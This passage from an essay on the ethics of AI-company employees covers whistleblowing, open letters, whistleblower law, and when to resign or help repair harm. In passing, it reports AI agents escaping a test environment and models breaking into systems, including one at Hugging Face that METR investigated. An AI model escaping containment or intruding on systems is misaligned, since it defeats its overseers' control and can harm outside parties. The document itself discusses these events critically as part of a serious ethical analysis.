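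The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) sets a firmer duty to speak out. Its members must serve their employers faithfully but put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If an engineer's judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. This duty applies even if she lacks proof that would convince an outsider or is unlikely to succeed.

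The NSPE code would therefore require the engineer with the two transcripts to report to an authority if she judged that the model endangered lives. The ACM code would require her to report the risk inside the company and then consider going further. Both codes make exceptions to confidentiality. The ACM's exception covers evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and lets members disclose it only to appropriate authorities. Neither code gives her general permission to talk to reporters.

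Hardly anybody at a frontier developer has to follow either code. The ACM can expel only its members, and membership is voluntary. The NSPE wrote its code for licensed engineers, but companies don't require a licence to train a model. In 2019 the body that runs American licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam because so few people took it. The codes are still useful as evidence of what experienced professionals think is reasonable.

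### From "Right to Warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees learned that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice facing Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million in such shares, who refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

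Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request resembles De George's third condition because it treats public disclosure as a last resort.

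Sayidali and colleagues argue that the problem persists. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will decide for themselves why it happened.

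Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter urging limits on military AI while the US Department of War was in dispute with Anthropic. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that officials were playing the companies off against one another, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Such a letter can matter even if officials ignore it, because an engineer can see from it how many others might join her in refusing.

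The largest letter so far is "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

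The companies did not resist the letter. OpenAI issued a sympathetic statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, many employees withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a launch-day copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who make up nearly a quarter of the total. Some may simply have wanted to avoid attention online. But if people hide their names on a letter that their own chief executive has signed, they will probably be much more careful about criticising him.

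### Hubinger and Marks

In September 2026 two senior Anthropic employees went further under their own names, in response to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had publicly resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that he and others at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he then wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

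Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, Cognitive Oversight, posted in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation.

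Neither post is clearly a disavowal in Collins's sense, which has to come from within a member's role. Marks said he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. Hubinger's post comes closer, because he was writing about the problem he is paid to work on, but he didn't say Anthropic had done anything wrong. A reader may conclude that no company should build a system it doesn't know how to make safe, but Hubinger didn't draw this conclusion, and his remark that Anthropic is trying its best suggests that he wouldn't.

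The posts are better described as testimony, because they tell the public what senior staff believe. This is valuable because outsiders often suspect that talk of catastrophe is marketing. But the posts would not by themselves end anyone's complicity. If Anthropic does wrong by building such systems and Hubinger's research helps it do so, his research will help just as much after the post as before. He could answer that his work makes the systems safer, but he could have made that defence of his work without posting anything.

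Staff who repeat what their employer already says seem to risk little compared with Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million. Within days of the two posts, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Speech that carries little risk is weaker evidence of sincerity, and politicians notice this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

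It is difficult to show that any of this speech changed policy. WLRN reports that lawmakers came under pressure after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. But members of Congress had already introduced two of the main bills in July, one requiring audits of AI developers and the other a way to shut their systems down. The Speaker of the House said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Nolan partly credits the July letter for OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to pause some training, but both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

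A statement can be worth making even if the employer approves of it. A letter signed by a chief executive may reach officials who would ignore an engineer. A better test of a statement is whether it asks the employer for something the employer hasn't already agreed to. "Right to Warn" asked companies to give up a power over their staff. "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the government, and nobody who signed it had to work differently the next day. An engineer who knows that a test was skipped hasn't met her duty to speak out by signing such a letter, because the letter doesn't mention the test.

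### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. This leaves a gap when dangerous conduct is legal, which "Right to Warn" criticizes. If no law requires a company to test its models, an employee who reports that it skipped a test may have reported nothing illegal. Lawmakers have begun to close the gap, though each measure excludes many people or disclosures.

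| Measure | Who can use it | What it covers | Protected audiences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
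| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, including former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules | The company, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public | Applies to the AI Act from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; security lapses that could let others take advanced AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people with authority inside the company | Bill before the Senate |

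California's SB 53 protects some reports about lawful conduct, but only from a small group of employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A safety evaluator would probably be covered, but the infrastructure engineer who came across the failed log probably wouldn't. The danger reported must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The medical model put only a few people in hospital. The law is more useful when a developer breaks its own commitments, because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If skipping a test breaches that framework, an evaluator can report the breach without proving that anyone was in danger.

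The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of law, but the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger may be a breach. The directive also sets looser conditions for speaking out than De George does. A worker may report to an authority without first complaining internally, and may go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. However, an engineer employed in San Francisco would struggle to use these protections against an American employer.

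The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, comes closest to closing the gap in America. To be protected, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that her company was failing to respond to a danger, even if its conduct was legal. If the company punished her, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to court. If she won, she would get her job back with double her lost pay. She could not sign these rights away in any contract, including a non-disparagement agreement like the one Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI.

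The bill would disappoint some of the people it is meant to help. It requires a danger to be "specific", which suits an engineer who can point to a failed test better than one who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone. It also wouldn't protect disclosures to the press or the public, such as the posts by Hubinger and Marks.

The bill has bipartisan support, and 22 groups have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also included whistleblower protections in a draft law on frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Washington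 weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years, which could leave California employees worse off if Congress later weakened the federal protections.

### Why technical staff stay silent

Legal protection will not help employees who never consider speaking out about harm. Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 high-level AI developers for her doctoral thesis, which she discusses in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. Many recognised that what their employers asked them to do had an ethical side, but felt they lacked the tools, or a supportive community, to decide well. One developer had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding the trade-off.

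Griffin found that developers who objected to a request tended to quit or resort to "malicious compliance", doing the job badly or claiming it wasn't technically possible. Whistleblowing often meant giving up any future career in the field. Malicious compliance may protect a developer's conscience, but it deceives her managers and doesn't warn the next person who receives the request that anything was wrong with it.

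David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents, about their ethical concerns. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Many engineers had noticed a problem but could not get it resolved, because their own position was precarious or because the organisation rewarded people for carrying on. This suggests that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems won't achieve much if they have no power to act on them.

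Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried that colleagues would see them as troublemakers, that speaking up would damage their relationships at work, and that nothing would change.

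None of these studies used a random sample, and none looked specifically at frontier developers, whose staff have more money and more choice of jobs than most workers. Some employees do speak, as the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring did, but the reply they received shows why others may not bother. Fear partly excuses an employee's silence, depending on how much she has to lose. The belief that speaking is pointless is a weaker excuse if she has never tried.

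### Secrets, loyalty and mistakes

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. An engineer who published exactly how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment might help someone else's agents do the same. Patients' records and instructions for making weapons need protection too. This is a strong reason to take such material to a regulator instead of the newspapers, but it does not justify saying nothing. A promise to keep trade secrets has little force when the secret is that managers skipped a safety test, because the company had no right to ask staff to help it hide a danger from the people exposed to it.

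Loyalty is an even weaker reason to stay silent. Some philosophers think that employment is only an exchange of labour for money, so the engineer owes no loyalty beyond her contract. Even if she does owe loyalty, speaking out can be consistent with it. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish the view that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience from the view that it is an ordinary duty through which an organisation corrects its own mistakes. On the ordinary-duty view, a safety evaluator who reports a skipped test is doing her job, and the manager who skipped it has let the organisation down. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open. Where leaders want the secret kept, loyalty to the company's stated purpose will conflict with obedience to its leaders, and someone who joined to build safe AI has good reason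 to choose the purpose.

The risk of error is harder to dismiss, and it grows with the number of people who could speak. Suppose 20 engineers each know a dangerous technical detail that should stay secret, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. An engineer who finds that all her colleagues have seen the same evidence and kept quiet should ask whether they know something she doesn't.

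They may be afraid, which the studies of silence suggest is common. She can find out by asking them. If they share her worry, several of them can go to the board together, which makes a mistake less likely and retaliation harder. If they have a good answer, she has spared herself and the company a false alarm. The curse is also much weaker for reports to a regulator, who can check a mistaken claim and drop it, whereas nobody can withdraw a dangerous detail from the internet.

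## The duty to resign

Suppose the infrastructure engineer has told the board and a regulator that managers skip safety tests, and the managers go on skipping them. Her work still keeps the machines running. If she quit, she would stop helping with the next launch, act on her convictions, and give outsiders more reason to believe her. But she would also lose her influence and access to information, and someone less careful might replace her.

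### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this choice its usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, school or government gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave, but if leaving is too easy, hardly anybody bothers to complain.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, says he spent months urging stronger restrictions on the military use of Google's AI (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). He resigned after the company signed a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. About 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal too, so speaking up can fail even when many employees do it.

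Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When ambitious parents move their children from a failing state school to a private one, the state school loses the parents most likely to demand improvements. An AI company could lose its careful staff in the same way. If 50 of its 1,000 engineers would refuse to work on an untested model, and all 50 resign in the spring, no one will be left to refuse that work in the autumn.

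Some people can't escape an organisation's harms by leaving it. Parents who move their children out of a bad public school still live in a town where other children are badly taught, and an engineer who fears a catastrophe would be no safer from it if she quit. This gives her a reason to stay and argue, but Hirschman saw that it could easily become an excuse. The worse an organisation behaves, the more important it seems to keep a decent person inside, so she can always justify staying longer.

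Hirschman described American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts, listened politely and continued the war. A safety evaluator whose managers thank her for every report and then launch the system anyway may be in the same position. She could decide in advance what would make her resign, such as a third launch without a key safety test, and tell a friend who will hold her to it.

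### George and the next applicant

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job keeps her away from them. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the research will continue and the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue it with more zeal.

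A consequentialist would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagreed. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life on, and it seems absurd to ask him to drop it because of what another chemist would do. Williams described this demand as an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

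George's colleague relies on the replaceability argument, which says that an employee makes little difference because someone else would do the same work. Suppose an engineer's team causes 100 units of harm while she works there. If she leaves and a slightly less skilled engineer replaces her, the team works more slowly and causes 98, so her departure prevents only 2 units. If a careless engineer replaces her, the harm rises to 104, so her departure adds 4.

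An employee usually won't know who would replace her. If the chance of a careless replacement is *p*, the harm she can expect to prevent by leaving is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*, so leaving reduces expected harm only if *p* is below one third. George's colleague claims to know that the replacement would be the zealous man, which would make *p* equal to 1, but most employees don't have this information.

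The company may also fail to fill the post. The table adds that possibility, again with invented figures.

| Who does her work after she leaves | Harm | Effect of her leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A less skilled but equally careful engineer | 98 | Saves 2 |
| A careless engineer | 104 | Adds 4 |
| Nobody | 85 | Saves 15 |

If there is a 10% chance that the post stays empty, leaving reduces the expected harm unless a replacement, if hired, is more than about 61% likely to be careless. The argument for staying therefore depends on how likely the post is to stay empty, which people who use the argument tend to ignore.

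A departure is more likely to leave a gap when the skill is scarce. When an engineer quits, companies compete for those who remain, so pay rises a little. Higher pay attracts a few new engineers but also leads companies to cut a few posts. If a 1% rise in pay attracts *s*% more engineers and makes companies cut *d*% of their posts, each departure reduces the number of engineers at work by *d*/(*d* + *s*) on average. With *d* = 1, the reduction is a fifth of an engineer if *s* = 4, but four fifths if *s* = 0.25 because few people can do the work. An experienced researcher at a frontier developer is therefore harder to replace than a recruiter.

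The calculation should also include what she does next. If her new job would prevent 10 units of harm, leaving results in 6 fewer units of harm than staying, even if a careless engineer replaces her.

Robert O'Callahan reasoned similarly before he left Google in September 2026. He worked on tools for designing chips, on a team that wanted to make AI much cheaper and faster. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he accepted his departure would have a very small effect, since millions of people contribute to AI, but denied that it would have none. He also says he found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that wouldn't speed AI up. A transfer would have ended his contribution without requiring him to leave Google, so it was sensible to look for one first.

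### Acts that are wrong whoever performs them

Some acts seem wrong even if someone else would certainly do them instead. If a gang offers me money to poison a well, I can't defend myself by saying that the next man on their list would have used more poison. Jonathan Glover names this idea after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary person can at least refuse to let lies enter the world through him.

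The reply works best for particular acts, such as signing a false safety report, which the release manager shouldn't do even if his deputy would sign a worse one. Replacing a broken machine isn't wrong in itself, and a job at an AI company combines many tasks, most of them harmless. An employee who objects to one task should normally refuse it. She has to resign only if her managers won't accept the refusal, or if the job consists mainly of work she shouldn't do.

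The reply also probably fails when the stakes are high enough. Williams imagined a traveller who comes upon a captain about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller will shoot one. Williams hated how easily a consequentialist would reach an answer, but he thought the traveller probably should shoot. If an engineer had strong evidence that her replacement would cause a disaster she could prevent, leaving merely to keep her own record clean would be self-indulgent. Engineers rarely have such evidence, though, and those who are well paid to stay have a motive to imagine that they do.

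### Hitzig, Sharma and Coxon

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, when the company began putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay in the *New York Times*. She had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that, while she didn't object to advertising as such, she worried that advertisers could manipulate people using what they had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. In her view, people had shared these things because they thought it had no hidden motive.

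OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements clearly separate from the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first ones to follow the company's rules but thought it would later have strong incentives to break them, as she believed Facebook had broken its promises about privacy. She suggested using income from some customers to pay for others' use, giving an independent body real power over how the company uses data, or putting the data in a trust with a legal duty to users. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, she concluded that OpenAI had "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

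Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same week, planning to study poetry. He had joined in 2023 and worked on defences against bioterrorism and on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In his letter he said he was proud of having achieved what he had hoped to, but that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one.

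Sharma's one criticism of the company in the letter is that it is hard "to truly let our values govern our actions". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presents the pressures he described as pressures on the safety team. But The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes a longer passage, in which he writes that he has seen the difficulty in himself as well as in the organisation. He names no decision he thought wrong, so a reader can't tell what Anthropic should have done differently.

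Neither departure had an obvious effect on the company's plans. Hitzig's essay was still useful because outsiders can check its prediction by watching whether OpenAI's later advertisements follow the company's original rules.

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered a safety role, but he said, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he consulted Daniel Kokotajlo, who told him that leaving was the right decision.

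Coxon made different complaints about his two employers. In posts quoted by CTech, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build the technology first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business starting. He objected to the race itself, and said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared the pressure would eventually make it do so.

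Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the post's views with about 1 million for Sharma's letter and 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because by September a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. He also warns that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, so the number of views doesn't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

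The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, note that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown also increased public attention to AI risk. A clearer direct consequence of the post came in October, when the speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

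By November he was speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. He told AFP, in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that he would ideally do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down. He plans to work for a non-profit.

Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a letter because he gave up shares by leaving. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). Suppose an outsider initially thinks a departing researcher is equally likely to sincerely fear a catastrophe or to want attention. If sincere people are five times as likely as attention-seekers to give up valuable shares, the outsider should now put the probability that Coxon is sincere at five in six, or about 83%. Coxon also still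 held shares in OpenAI, which would probably be worth less if governments acted on his warnings.

An employee's sacrifice in resigning is evidence only of what he believes, and people have given up more than money for false beliefs. To judge whether he is right, an outsider needs arguments and facts about the systems. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that another doomsday post leaves the public unsettled and unsure what to do. A regulator would learn more from a resignation with one documented example of a skipped test than from a resignation alone, even if far fewer people read it.

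### Safety researchers inside the companies

When Coxon turned down a safety role, he took a side in an older dispute over whether people who fear advanced AI should do safety research at the companies building it.

People who favour working inside AI companies say that the most important systems exist only there. An outsider can't change how a company trains an unreleased model, and usually can't examine one without the company's permission. Safety methods also have to work in real products. Sharma's team put defences against bioterrorism into Anthropic's products, which he couldn't have done from a university. If everyone with concerns about safety left, people without those concerns would make the decisions. On this view, someone will build powerful AI in any case, so it is better to have cautious companies at the frontier, with safety researchers who can show the rest of the industry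 what is possible.

Their opponents answer that safety researchers help the companies win the race. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The researchers' names reassure recruits and politicians. Opponents add that each company goes faster because it wants a careful company to be at the front. They also argue that well-paid people surrounded by friendly colleagues find it hard to notice when they should leave.

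Paul Christiano, who helped develop the rating method at OpenAI, has defended that work partly by arguing that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, which is another use of the replaceability argument. The argument is plausible for a method that several groups were already approaching, but it also reduces the credit that safety researchers can claim. If competitors would soon have found the commercially useful parts of their work, they might soon have found the safeguards too.

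Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), he had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks self-improving AI could bring great benefits if it were safe, but that nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned, to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

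METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face supports both sides of the debate over whether employees should resign. Outsiders read the agents' messages, which weakens the claim that useful work has to happen inside the company. But their access was brief and didn't extend to OpenAI's safeguards or training, which an employee on the monitoring team could have examined for months.

The opponents' arguments are strong against an employee who can't name anything her presence has changed. A researcher has a good reason to stay if she can point to a launch that the company delayed because of her tests, or a safeguard that it wouldn't otherwise have installed. If after two years she can point only to papers and a respectful hearing, she is probably doing more for the company's reputation than for anyone's safety. Hubinger stays at Anthropic despite his fear that AI could kill everyone.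 His position is coherent if his research reduces that danger more than it adds to it by helping the company race, but he is badly placed to judge this alone because his career depends on the answer.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of an atomic bomb but feared that Germany would build one, and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on their bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

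Joseph Rotblat described his departure from the Manhattan Project in his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project". Security officers had accused him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he had promised not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. The work continued, and he learned of the bombing of Hiroshima from the radio.

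Rotblat's resignation sent no signal, and the project could easily replace him. Some colleagues who stayed tried to influence the government. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck urged it to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and in July 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman, which didn't reach him before Hiroshima. They failed too, so their example gives little reason to think Rotblat would have achieved more by staying.

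His departure mattered more for what he did afterwards. He turned to the medical uses of physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He might have done all this after staying until August 1945, as several of his colleagues did, but few of them could argue as convincingly that a scientist can stop working on a weapon.

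Rotblat had joined because Germany might build a bomb first, and he left when that reason no longer held. Many AI employees have a similar reason for staying, which is that a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. Their reason is much harder to test, because some competitor will always look less careful, whereas Germany either had a bomb project or didn't. An employee who relies on this reason should be able to say what would end it, or it will justify staying whatever happens. It might end with a binding agreement among the main developers, or with her own company becoming as careless as the rivals she worries about.

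Rotblat also explained why others stayed after the German threat had gone. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, some wanted to put off debating its use until after the test, and some feared for their careers. All three motives exist at AI companies, where waiting is especially tempting because another model is usually about to finish training.

### What an employee leaves behind

An employee who resigns stops making new contributions, but her past work may continue to contribute. Coxon's departure did not change the models he had helped to train or his part in building them.

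Resigning also ends an engineer's membership in the company. A person can give up a job, unlike citizenship as Arendt describes it, so the engineer no longer has to answer as a member for what the company does next. But she also gives up the role from which, on Collins's account, she could disavow what it has already done, so a post on X the morning after she leaves is too late. If she wants to disavow the skipped tests, she should do so while she still works there, for example in a final incident review or in a frank answer if the company asks departing staff for their reasons.

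If she tells her managers only that she wants a change, her colleagues learn nothing from her departure, and the managers can describe it however they like. She has stopped helping with launches, which is worth something, but the company will treat her resignation as ordinary turnover.

### Shares, visas and families

People who stay in a job they have doubts about often say they can't afford to leave. How far this excuses them depends on what they would lose and how much harm their work does.

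Unvested shares are usually the weakest excuse. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and will receive $1.5 million in shares if she stays for three more years. If she resigns, she gives up a large gain, but she can still find a well-paid job and has lost nothing she needs. She also hasn't earned the shares yet, and to earn them she would have to do three more years of the work she objects to. (Shares she already owns raise a different question, which is whether she may keep what she gained from a wrong.)

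A short delay in resigning is easier to defend than a long one. If an employee's shares vest in two months and she can spend that time writing documentation for her successor, waiting does little harm. If she would spend it training the model that worries her, she is accepting payment for work she believes is wrong. To test whether the shares are her reason for staying, she can ask whether she would resign today if they had already vested.

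A visa can be a strong excuse for not resigning. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has 60 days after her job ends to find another employer to sponsor her, obtain a different immigration status or leave the country. She might have to take her children out of school or return to a country where she isn't safe. But she can look for a new sponsor before she resigns, and someone with her skills will often find one. So the visa may excuse her for staying six months, but not for staying years without looking for another sponsor.

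The hardship that resigning causes a family varies too much for a general rule. An employee whose husband is in the middle of cancer treatment covered by the company's health plan has about as good an excuse for staying as anyone could. American law often lets a former employee keep the plan for up to 18 months if she pays the full price, which helps a family with savings much more than one without. A large mortgage is a weaker excuse if the family could move somewhere cheaper. Williams gave George poor health and small children so that refusing the job would bring hardship, and part of it would fall on children who never chose his principles. If George took the job for their sake, few people would blame him much.

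An excuse for staying reduces an employee's blame but doesn't make her work less harmful. If she can't leave yet, she may still be able to refuse the worst tasks, move to a team that does less damage, or start saving so that she can leave later.

### When each view requires resignation

| View | She must resign if | She may stay if |
|---|---|---|
| Only personal fault counts | Her job requires her to do something wrong, and she can neither refuse the task nor transfer | The wrong is someone else's, and she has reported what she knows |
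| Taking part is complicity | She knows, or ought to know, that her work contributes to a serious and continuing wrong, she can't redirect it, and the good she does there doesn't justify it | The wrong was a single lapse, or her contribution is remote and leaving would cost her a great deal |
| Membership creates duties | The company continues the wrong and leaves her no way to reject it in her role | She can still disavow the wrong at work, or help the company answer for it |

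In the original hospital case, in which one manager waived one test, none of these views requires the infrastructure engineer to resign. She did nothing wrong, she didn't knowingly contribute to the waiver, and as a member of the company she can do more for the patients by staying.

If managers skip the test before every launch and ignore all complaints, the release manager is the first employee who may have to resign. He must refuse to sign the next waiver, and resign if managers insist that he sign or leave. On the complicity view, the pre-training engineer should probably resign too, unless she has a realistic chance of getting the tests restored, because her contribution is large and she has other job offers. If her replacement were likely to do more harm, that would still be a reason to stay, but she would need better evidence of this than a general belief that careful people are rare.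 On either view, the office IT worker could stay.

The membership view is the least likely to require resignation, because only a member can perform most of the duties it creates. On Collins's account, an engineer who can write frankly in incident reviews has a reason to stay and do so. If managers rewrite her reviews and forbid her to discuss the tests, she can no longer use her role to reject the wrong, and she can't plead that she didn't know about it. Leaving is then the clearest way she has left to stop going along with it.

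Whether an employee should resign over catastrophic risk depends mainly on what she believes after considering the evidence fairly. If a capability researcher concludes that her company is exposing everyone to a grave and unjustified danger, refusing one task won't help, because most of her work adds to that danger. She should move to work that reduces it, inside the company if she can have a real effect there and elsewhere if she can't. A colleague who has examined the same evidence and found the danger small has no such duty, though she should reexamine the evidence if a friend whose judgment she trusts resigns over it.

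## The duty to help repair the harm

Resigning doesn't help the patients who are already in hospital. They may need money, and they will want to know what went wrong. A reparative duty is a duty to help repair a harm through disclosure, apology, compensation or correction. The release manager who waived the test plainly has one, but it is less obvious why the infrastructure engineer, who isn't to blame for the injuries, should have one too.

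### Why repair requires less fault than punishment

In *Reparative Justice*, the philosopher Erin Kelly argues that we can seldom be sure a wrongdoer was capable of doing better, because genes, upbringing and experience affect what a person can recognise as a reason for acting. Without that confidence, it is hard to justify making him suffer on the grounds that he deserves it. But whether or not he deserves to suffer, the harm causes losses, and if he doesn't bear them, the victims or people who had nothing to do with it will.

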